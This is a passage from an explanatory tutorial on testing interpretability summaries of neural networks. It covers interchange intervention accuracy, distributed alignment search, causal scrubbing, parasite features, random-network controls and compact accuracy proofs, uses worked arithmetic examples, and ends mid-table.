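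On the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. On the source input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs, and its two nodes have the values 1 and 0. If these values are copied into the base run, both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm predicts yes, and the network also outputs yes. The 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources give 256 such swaps for the first check, and all of them succeed.

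### Scoring the swaps

Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. For a set of base and source inputs,

IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested).

A high IIA can be misleading because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. With random digits, the units column produces a carry 45% of the time, so the base and the source have the same carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. A network that adds correctly gets an IIA of about 50% even if the chosen node has no effect on the output. If all the swaps that should change nothing succeed, an IIA of 70% means only 39% of the swaps that should change the answer succeed, since 0.505 + 0.39 × 0.495 is about 0.70. Anyone reporting IIA should therefore give a separate figure for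 the swaps that should change the answer, or at least give the IIA of an alignment with a node that has no effect.

### Learning where the variable sits

A network may not keep the carry in a single node. Suppose t is the total of the two tens digits and c is the carry from the units, and the network stores them in two nodes as t + 2c and 2t − c. It works out the tens digit of the answer as three fifths of the first node plus one fifth of the second, which equals t + c. (All these numbers are invented.)

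| | First node | Second node | Tens digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, 12 + 34 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Source, 17 + 25 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Base with the first node swapped | 5 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Base with the second node swapped | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Base with only the carry swapped | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Swapping either node alone mixes up t and c. Swapping the carry requires changing both nodes together, with the first rising by 2 for every 1 that the second falls.

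*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such directions. It rotates the list of activations, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, and swaps only some of the new coordinates before rotating back. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, and the columns of R are the directions to swap (at right angles to each other and of length 1), the new activations are

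h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

In the example, R has a single column, (2, −1)/√5, and the formula gives 6 and 7. DAS starts with an arbitrary R and adjusts it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, to bring the network's output after each swap closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's weights stay fixed.

DAS adjusts R to do well on the same kind of swap that IIA measures, so it could find directions that just happen to produce the right outputs. Researchers need to test on fresh inputs and run control experiments to guard against this.

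### Price brackets in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a large language model. They studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-weight model that could follow simple instructions. They gave it the price of an item and asked it to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. The model answered correctly 85% of the time.

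The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly, so they could not tell from Alpaca's correct answers which one it used. They looked for each algorithm's variables in seven of the model's 32 layers, using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions a variable needs. For the first algorithm below, suppose the base has a price of 5 dollars and a bracket of 3 to 8 dollars, and the source has a price below its bracket. After the swap, the algorithm treats the 5 dollars as too low and predicts "no".

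| Variable in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly did better, although these figures are the best from many places in the network and three training runs. The rotation had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so Wu, Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a network with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The method reached an IIA of up to 69%, little better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The directions it found in this network failed completely when the researchers changed the instructions or the inputs.

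The directions in Alpaca generalized much better to changed prompts. Directions learned with a bracket of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars gave an IIA of 0.94, and 0.95 when tested with a bracket of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. Adding irrelevant text before the question, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", reduced the best IIA for the second algorithm only from 0.86 to 0.83.

This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the limits of the bracket. It is weaker evidence against the other two algorithms, because the model might store their variables in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. All four algorithms always give the right answer, so none of them predicts the mistakes Alpaca made 15% of the time. An algorithm that reproduced those mistakes could in principle reach an IIA of 100%.

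Researchers can also miss the right algorithm because they never thought of it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this limitation. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the algorithm from measurements of the system instead. They prove this can work when a few hidden factors carry all the influence between the measured parts, which may not be true of a given network.

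### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it got every sum right. They then used DAS to find how much of the sum each of its 12 layers had computed. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. If the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 7, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's should give 6 + 4 = 10.

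Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had finished the sum. Between those layers, no candidate with an intermediate step fitted perfectly. Of the three possible partial sums, the sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second.

Another candidate summary computes the total in one step and passes it on. It had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the network adds.

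### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions are usually meant to change the output in a predicted way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that instead makes every replacement that should leave the network's performance unchanged if the summary is correct, then measures how much performance drops.

If a node holds only the carry from the units, its activation on 12 + 34 should be interchangeable with its activation on 41 + 27, since neither has a carry, but not with its activation on 17 + 25, which has one. Any part of the network that is unimportant according to the summary can take its activations from a random input. The test works backwards from the output. At each step it chooses a random input with the right value of the variable, then does the same for whatever feeds into that step. Each path through the network gets its own inputs, so the output can't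 depend on any connection between paths that the summary leaves out.

The score is the share of loss recovered:

(scrubbed loss − baseline loss) / (model loss − baseline loss)

The baseline is usually the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A perfect summary scores 100%, and one no better than shuffling scores 0%.

Redwood Research used this to test a summary of a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On random strings, the network was right 99.99% of the time. From earlier work, the researchers believed that it applied two tests:

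1. The string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and starts with an opening one.
2. Counting from any position to the end, no more than half the parentheses are opening ones.

The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second, because its last character on its own is an opening parenthesis. The researchers believed that two attention heads carried out the first test and a third head the second. They scored several versions of this summary:

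| Version of the summary | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Two heads compare the numbers of parentheses, and a third applies the second test | 88% |
| The two heads also check the first parenthesis | 93% |
| The second test, position by position | 77% |
| The same, with a corrected account of how the network counts | 84% |
| Detailed accounts of both tests together | 72% |

In the last version, the loss was 0.0003 for the original network, 1.22 for the scrubbed network and 4.30 after shuffling. The scrubbed network therefore kept (1.22 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30) = 72% of the original's improvement over shuffling.

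Part of the shortfall arose because the attention head that calculated the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string also gave some weight to earlier positions, which the summary left out. Accounting for this raised the score from 77% to 84%. The researchers also found initial evidence that another head, which they had called unimportant in their summary, detects some failures of the second test.

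Small errors were especially damaging in the position-by-position version. The network rejects a string if it detects a problem anywhere, and scrubbing took the activations at up to 40 positions from different strings. Often at least one of those activations contained a sign of imbalance that the summary had missed, so the scrubbed network rejected most balanced strings.

### What a scrubbing score means

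The version that scored 88% was wrong about the first parenthesis, but this wasn't obvious from its score. A false summary can score well if the variable it names is strongly correlated with the one the network uses. The researchers found the mistake by plotting how the heads responded to particular strings.

Adding detail to a summary can raise its score without making the summary more accurate. When the researchers divided the activations at each position into four parts and drew each part from a different string, the score for the position-by-position version rose from 77% to 84%. They don't think this was a real improvement, because mixing the parts probably diluted the signs of imbalance that had exposed the error. They suggest letting an adversary choose among the replacements that a summary permits. The adversary could draw all four parts from the same string, which would bring the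 score back to 77%.

The baseline is also very easy to beat. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignores its input and gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of 0.573. On the same scale, it would recover about 87% of the loss, more than the detailed version's 72% and nearly as much as the first version. One of the researchers conceded that they should have included this comparison, but argued that the 72% was still meaningful. The network is extremely confident, so the mistakes it makes when scrubbed add a lot to the loss, and the researcher expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant answer once its confidence was adjusted. That seems plausible, but reporting the adjusted loss would have been better than relying on this expectation.

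This method can't test a summary that allows swaps only between inputs with the same property if no two inputs in the data share it. A reader suggested also making changes that should alter the output. One of the researchers replied that this could put the network into states that never occur on real inputs, so even a correct summary might fail. Interchange interventions carry this risk. In the addition example, 12 + 34 with a carry of 1 is such a state, because 2 + 4 never produces a carry. Scrubbing can also be slow, because the number of paths, and so the number of runs, can grow exponentially with the size of the summary.

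Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing* that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He said he would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he did not know whether lower scores meant "mostly right" or "useless". He proposed using the score to search for explanations and judging them by whether they help with something else, such as finding inputs that fool the network.

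In a later review, he still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but wished he had never tried to produce faithful explanations of networks. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that is not a toy. This is one researcher's judgement, and a commenter on the same page disputed his remark that there had been little follow-up work. But he sensibly suggested pairing the score with a task that a good summary should make possible, which makes the score easier to interpret.

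### What to do with a middling score

Pîslar and colleagues ask what it would mean if 70% of interchange interventions succeeded. The algorithm could be mostly right or a misleading account of the network. A researcher who gets this score can narrow the scope, refine the algorithm or use different algorithms for different inputs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looks for a subset of examples on which the algorithm holds without exception. The networks in that study judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. The researchers treated 1,000 examples as points and joined two points if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every point is joined to every other, so that the algorithm holds for every swap within the group. This standard is demanding because one failed swap is enough to keep two examples from being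 in the same group.

Refining the algorithm is better when the failures have something in common. For example, adding the check on the first parenthesis to the bracket summary raised the score from 88% to 93% without reducing the scope.

Pîslar and colleagues took the third approach with their GPT-2 networks, because the middle layers seemed to have reached different stages of the sum on different inputs. Their procedure is:

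1. Choose the lowest acceptable IIA.
2. For each candidate algorithm, try swaps between all pairs of inputs.
3. Starting with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often, collect as many as possible for each algorithm without its IIA falling below the limit.
4. Assign the largest collection to its algorithm, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
5. Assign any inputs left at the end to the one-step algorithm, which explains nothing.

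The *strength* of a combined summary is the share of inputs that receive an informative algorithm. Requiring a higher IIA generally reduces the strength. On the three-number sums, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms did when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1.

The gain was larger on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)". When the required IIA was 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the task's 64 possible inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At 80%, every algorithm and combination covered all the inputs, so that threshold was too lenient to distinguish between them.

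These combinations describe the tested inputs better, but they would be hard to use for prediction because the procedure doesn't give a rule for deciding which algorithm applies to a new input. It only groups the tested inputs by algorithm, using the same swaps that determine the score, and it scores only swaps within a group. If someone noticed, for instance, that one algorithm applied whenever the first number was small, they could test that rule on held-out inputs.

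### Testing the tests

Nobody knows the true algorithm in most networks, so it is hard to tell whether an incorrect summary can have a high IIA. Méloux and colleagues therefore tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known high-level descriptions. The systems include a gas that approximately obeys the ideal gas law, the MOS 6502 processor and a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a short program. They also made incorrect descriptions of each system and checked which measures distinguished these from the correct one.

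Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall. The researchers then built six harder tests, in which the incorrect description gives the same outputs as the correct one or fails only after particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected the incorrect description in two of the six.

One reason is that IIA checks only the final output, so errors in intermediate variables can go unnoticed. Another is that it doesn't disturb parts of the network that the summary leaves out. Suppose a summary of an adding network includes only the carry node, but a second node also affects the tens digit. Swapping the carry node's value may give the predicted output every time, because the second node keeps its value from the base input.

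Méloux and colleagues propose the *causal abstraction error* (CAE), the average difference between the description's values and the system's translated values over many random interventions. Some interventions change several variables at once, and some add noise to the parts the description leaves out. If the description is correct, that noise should have no effect. CAE detected all six faults, while a version without the added noise detected four.

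For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish correct from incorrect descriptions reliably, but rare faults take longer to find. In tests on transformers that rank the numbers in a list, the incorrect description failed only when the first number was the smallest. This happens on average in one in five lists of five numbers, and in one in fifteen lists of fifteen. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. By the same reasoning, a fault that affects 1% of interventions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 random interventions.

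These results give good reason not to rely on IIA alone, but CAE's perfect record deserves some caution because the same researchers designed both the measure and the tests. The noise can also push a system into states it would never reach on its own, which made the correct description look worse in one of the six tests. CAE is also harder to apply to a neural network. IIA only requires copying activations from one run to another, but the main version of CAE requires generating activations that represent any chosen value of a variable. In all ten systems, the researchers already knew the correct alignment map. CAE takes this map as given, so a sufficiently contrived map could still pass (the next section covers how easily this can happen).

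## When different algorithms pass the same test

A summary that passes every interchange intervention may not be the only one that does. Suppose a network computes 2x + 2, and its output depends on a single node that holds x + 1. Someone runs the network on a base input of 1 but replaces the node's value with its value on a source input of 4. The output changes from 4 to 10, and two algorithms predict this:

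| Algorithm | What a node value of v stands for | Intermediate value after the swap | Predicted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one, then double | v | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Double, then add two | 2(v − 1) | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

The same happens for every base and source, so both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The scale of an activation is arbitrary, and training could just as well have put 3x − 7 in the node and adjusted the weights after it, so the fact that the node holds x + 1 is not a good reason to prefer the first algorithm. These two algorithms are closely related, since each one's intermediate value can be calculated from the other's. Researchers have also found that much less similar algorithms can pass the same tests.

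### Searching a small network exhaustively

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to let the researchers test huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their first example is a network with two inputs, A and B, two middle layers of three nodes each, and one output. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

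One way to explain such a network is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the activations. The researchers tried two algorithms:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either algorithm. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that could fit into a network of this depth, so other formulas might have passed too.

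Another way is to find a circuit that can do the task on its own, and then work out which logical operation each node performs. In the same network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly after the researchers removed everything else. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, which makes 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives a much smaller count of 25.)

These totals overstate the problem for someone who only wants a proxy algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and many of the circuits probably overlap. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so few inputs could expose a wrong interpretation. Both algorithms they tried passed the test, which is more worrying.

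Larger networks had more explanations. The researchers trained networks on a range of simple logical operations and varied the width of the two middle layers. These are the median numbers of explanations they found, leaving out networks where they found none:

| Search | Two nodes per layer | Five nodes per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

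No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers. They found 3,209 valid circuits, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

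Redundancy is one reason for such numbers. If a network has two routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them still does the task perfectly, so its success alone isn't evidence that the full network relies only on that route. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments either, and the researchers question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

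### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Distributed alignment search, the method from the previous section that learns where a variable sits, uses a rotation as its alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. It allows any one-to-one translation of a layer's activations, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom, nearly any algorithm passes. Their theorem says that an alignment map with an IIA of 100% exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

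1. The possible inputs form a list that someone could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough nodes, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, with at least one node to spare in each layer.
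5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

Most of these are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights. Because of the fifth, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gets the task right. The rule that drops carries can't pass on a network that adds correctly, because the two give different answers to 47 + 58 even without an intervention.

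An algorithm can do the task correctly and still be absurd. One such algorithm records whether the first number is odd or even, adds the two numbers, and then adds another 10 if the record is wrong. The record is never wrong on an ordinary run, so the algorithm always adds correctly. With 12 + 34 as the base and 17 + 25 as the source, swapping the record changes it from "even" to "odd", which is wrong for 12, so the algorithm predicts 56. Column addition also predicts 56 when the carry is swapped instead. By the theorem, a network that adds correctly and meets the other assumptions has an alignment map under which the absurd algorithm passes every swap of the record.

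The proof uses the map as a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can translate those for 12 + 34 into the pair "even" and "12 + 34", and those for 17 + 25 into "odd" and "17 + 25". (In practice, these labels are numbers.) Replacing the first label for 12 + 34 with the one for 17 + 25 gives "odd" and "12 + 34", a pair that never occurs on a real input. The map has to translate this pair back into activations, but nothing restricts which ones, so it can use activations that make the network output 56. These exist by the third assumption. The proof does this for every possible combination, layer by layer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little except a record of its input and the ability to produce every output.

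### Perfect scores from random networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could learn such maps in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The alignment map was itself an invertible neural network.

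After training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights could do the task. But the alignment map reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random.

A simple check, using the same sentence as both the base and the source, would have exposed these models. The swap then changes nothing, so the network gives its own answer, which will often be wrong for an untrained model. This is why the theorem needs its fifth assumption.

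The obvious remedy is to restrict how complicated the map can be. Sutter and colleagues tracked the 410-million-weight model during training, and it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Their most complicated map had an IIA of nearly 100% from the start, while the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, so the linear map was more informative here.

But restricting the map assumes that the network stores its variables in a form that such a map can isolate, and evidence is growing that networks store some information in other ways. A researcher who allows only linear maps may reject a correct summary, while one who allows any map may accept an absurd one. The paper calls this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and offers no principled way to resolve it. It recommends linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variable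 linearly.

Testing on unseen inputs also helps. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a map learned from a limited set of examples may not work on others. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The result therefore depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

### Joining two unrelated directions

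False alignments are possible even with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about grammar. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". It should continue with "is" whether the subject is "the man" or "the woman". Suppose someone proposes the silly rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

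In a model that gets these verbs right, one direction in some layer might control whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a node to that layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The node has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves as before. But an alignment map can treat a direction halfway between the new node and the verb direction as a single variable. Swapping this variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the gender node and also pushes the activations along the verb direction, so the model writes "are". This looks like evidence for the silly rule, even though the model never uses the gender node.

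Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs into two groups, with an unrelated *steering direction*, which changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it. Real models already contain many directions that happen to separate their inputs, so nobody has to add the discriminative direction by hand.

A carry can be parasitic too. Suppose an adding network records the carry in one direction, as about 1 when there is a carry and about −1 when there isn't, but never uses this record. A second direction is 0 on every real input. Pushing it above 1.5 would raise the answer by 10, and pushing it below −1.5 would lower the answer by 10. With these invented activations, a swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 works like this:

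| Run | Carry record | Steering direction | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | 29 |
| 27 + 64 with the joint variable swapped | −1 | −2 | 81 |
| 27 + 64 with only the carry record swapped | −1 | 0 | 91 |

Column addition without the carry also gives 81, so the joint swap succeeds. The problem appears in the last row, where changing the record alone has no effect.

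In this example, the swap changes the steering value by λ times the difference between the two carry records, where λ is a number that the alignment map sets. The table uses λ = 1. Suppose the records always stay within 0.1 of 1 or −1. The records for an input with a carry and an input without one then differ by at least 1.8, and the records for two inputs of the same kind differ by at most 0.2. Any λ between 1.5/1.8 (about 0.83) and 1.5/0.2 (7.5) makes every swap succeed, because the swap then changes the answer exactly when it should.

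Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. A suitable linear map exists if the two groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. Their proof also assumes, without listing it, that the algorithm gives the same outputs as the network when nobody intervenes. Column addition meets this condition for a network that adds correctly, but the silly grammar rule does not.

Rotations are safer because they can't magnify a difference. If the two directions are at right angles, a swap along one rotated direction moves the steering value by at most half the difference between the records. In the example, this is at most 1.1, less than the 1.5 needed. Rotations can still produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

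### A carry that Llama may not use

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models. Their alignment map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the activations, then applied another linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, they found a variable that made the subject's gender control the verb. Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so this result is harmless in itself.

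The result for addition is more troubling. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and researchers who built an interpretability benchmark had suggested that it might use a carry, but searches using rotations had failed to find one. With the more flexible map, researchers found a variable that changed the tens digit as column addition predicts, which seems to support the summary "it adds the digits and carries".

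Sutter and colleagues then removed the two coordinates from the layer where the swaps worked best. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. Adding the units produces a carry in 45% of two-digit sums with random digits, so a network that relied on these coordinates for the carry should have made many more mistakes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

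They also trained maps to make the same carry variable change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. An algorithm in which the carry adds 7 to the answer makes no sense, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the network uses column addition.

Finally, they moved the activations to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry lay at different positions along one diagonal, but the answer changed only when the activations moved along the other diagonal. When they made the same plot for the genuine rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

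Together, these results are good evidence that the identified variable is parasitic. Llama might still use a carry but store it in a form that these maps can't isolate.

Requiring the map to work on unseen inputs would not have ruled out every parasite feature. In another experiment, Llama judged whether sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make this judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, and tested it on nouns and adjectives not used in training. Swaps between the two kinds of subject still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

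### The earlier dispute over illusions

Parasite features extend an older argument about *interpretability illusions*. According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues (2024) described these as cases where a swap combines a direction that can't affect the output with a dormant one that steers the output but doesn't separate the real inputs. They considered explanations based on such swaps unfaithful because the swaps exploit directions that the rest of the network doesn't use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had earlier studied Alpaca's price brackets, replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly along such a direction. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the original paper and the reply.

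The reply seems right about the criterion. A network can store a variable in several nodes and use only some of them, and a map that includes the unused ones may still describe the variable correctly. Sutter and colleagues' objection is therefore that the two directions are unrelated in the network's normal operation, which they admit is hard to define. Grammar can tell us whether gender and verbs are related, but for a carry and the tens digit, which ought to be related, researchers need evidence such as removals and plots.

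According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also defended their method by pointing out that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. This changes the question from whether an explanation is true to whether it is useful.

### Comparing with untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some signals matched the emotions by chance.

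In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that people who study neural networks make similar mistakes. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations were correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about film reviews, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence.

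They recommend applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights and checking whether the trained network does better. For example, suppose a researcher repeats an alignment search on 19 random copies. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of them. When Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test on probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

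This control would have worked against the unrestricted maps, because a score of 100% means little if a random network gets the same. It is less reliable against parasite features. An untrained model may have no direction that reliably turns "is" into "are", so the trained model could score higher even though the feature is parasitic. In that case, testing an absurd algorithm on the same trained network is a better control, as the carry that adds 7 showed.

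Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". A summary that passes is better than one that would fit anything, but a different summary might pass too.

### One true algorithm or several useful ones

*Realists* think that each network has one true explanatory algorithm for researchers to discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose definition of explanatory faithfulness appeared earlier, are realists. A realist can accept all the results above and conclude that the tests are too weak. Researchers can read every weight of a network and change any activation, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. If two algorithms pass the same test, another experiment may well distinguish them, as swapping the carry record alone did in the invented example.

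*Pragmatists* regard an explanation as a tool for answering particular questions, so there may be several good ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position but still holds that some explanations are better than others. Researchers should specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Which explanation has the smallest error is then a matter of fact, although several may tie. The paper also recommends reporting how uncertain an explanation is, as a clinical trial does for the effect of a drug. If several tie, the researcher would report them all.

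In their earlier paper, Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Realists could reply that the difference between the two XOR algorithms matters because their intermediate steps are different.

In practice, the two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Both have reason to reject the parasitic carry as a summary of how Llama adds, because it wrongly predicts the effect of removing the carry. They disagree more about cases like doubling first and adding first in the one-node network at the start of this section, where no swap can distinguish the algorithms. Anyone who only needs to predict or control that network can use either one. The pragmatic view seems sufficient for most uses of a summary, as long as the list of questions covers everything users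 plan to do with the summary.

Using several kinds of evidence is sensible on either view. Méloux and colleagues suggest testing an explanation against multiple criteria and requiring a causal reason for leaving out parts of the network. Researchers also made progress in the dispute over how networks do modular addition by comparing embeddings, scores and the inputs to individual neurons.

### Networks with a planted algorithm

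Researchers can check a method on networks whose algorithm they already know, as with the simulated systems in the previous section. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know where each variable is stored. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained with interchange interventions so that chosen parts carry out chosen steps of a known algorithm and the other parts have little influence.

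A good method should find the planted algorithm and reject wrong ones. A method that uses an unrestricted alignment map would find the planted algorithm but also accept many others.

A method that works on networks with a planted algorithm may not work on others. Compiled weights are much tidier than those from ordinary training. Networks like those in InterpBench have more natural weights, but they are trained to respond as the algorithm predicts when activations are swapped between inputs, and many methods use the same kind of swap as a test. An ordinary network may also follow no short algorithm, and a method tested only on networks with a planted algorithm might report one anyway.

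### A checklist

Before accepting a summary because of a high intervention score, check the following:

1. What kind of alignment map did the researchers allow, and how much could they adjust it?
2. Did they put rival algorithms through the same search, including an absurd one?
3. How well does the same method score on copies of the network with random weights?
4. Does the alignment work on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names, as well as on new examples of the old kind?
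5. Does the network give the algorithm's output when the base and the source are the same?
6. What happens if someone swaps only the direction that separates the inputs, or removes the variable altogether?
7. Which other algorithms also passed, and do they disagree about anything the summary's users plan to do?

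## Bounding the error of a summary

The tests described so far run the network on only some of its inputs, so a summary that passes them can still be wrong about the rest. Suppose the summary disagrees with the network on a share p of inputs. The probability that n independent random tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p after a run of tests with no disagreement:

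(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without an error, the summary could still be wrong on one input in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires 3 million error-free tests, all on fresh inputs.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If none of the test sums contains a digit above 4, no column produces a carry, and a network that loses carries will pass any number of tests. The bound does not limit that network's error on prices such as 4.99.

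Knowing the algorithm can sometimes give a better bound on the error. When adding two numbers, each column has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. If someone proves that a machine treats every column the same way and passes only the carry to the next, checking those 200 cases shows that it is right on sums of any length. For a trained network, the hard part is proving that it works like this, because whatever the summary leaves out might change the answer.

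### Turning a summary into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a summary to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each proof combines a program that calculates the bound from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, the bound is never higher than the true accuracy. Wherever the summary leaves something out, the program uses the least favourable value.

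A good proof of a network's accuracy is short and tight. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound, and its tightness is the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but this is impossible for most networks.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head, and on average they got 99.92% of all sequences right. The summary is that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so with 63, 60, 12 and 5, the 63 gets about 98% of the attention. The hardest case is when the other three numbers are all one less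 than the largest, which then gets only about 53%.

As with "it adds correctly", the fidelity of "it outputs the largest number" equals the network's accuracy, so a lower bound on one is a lower bound on the other. The researchers tried 102 kinds of proof, including these:

| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
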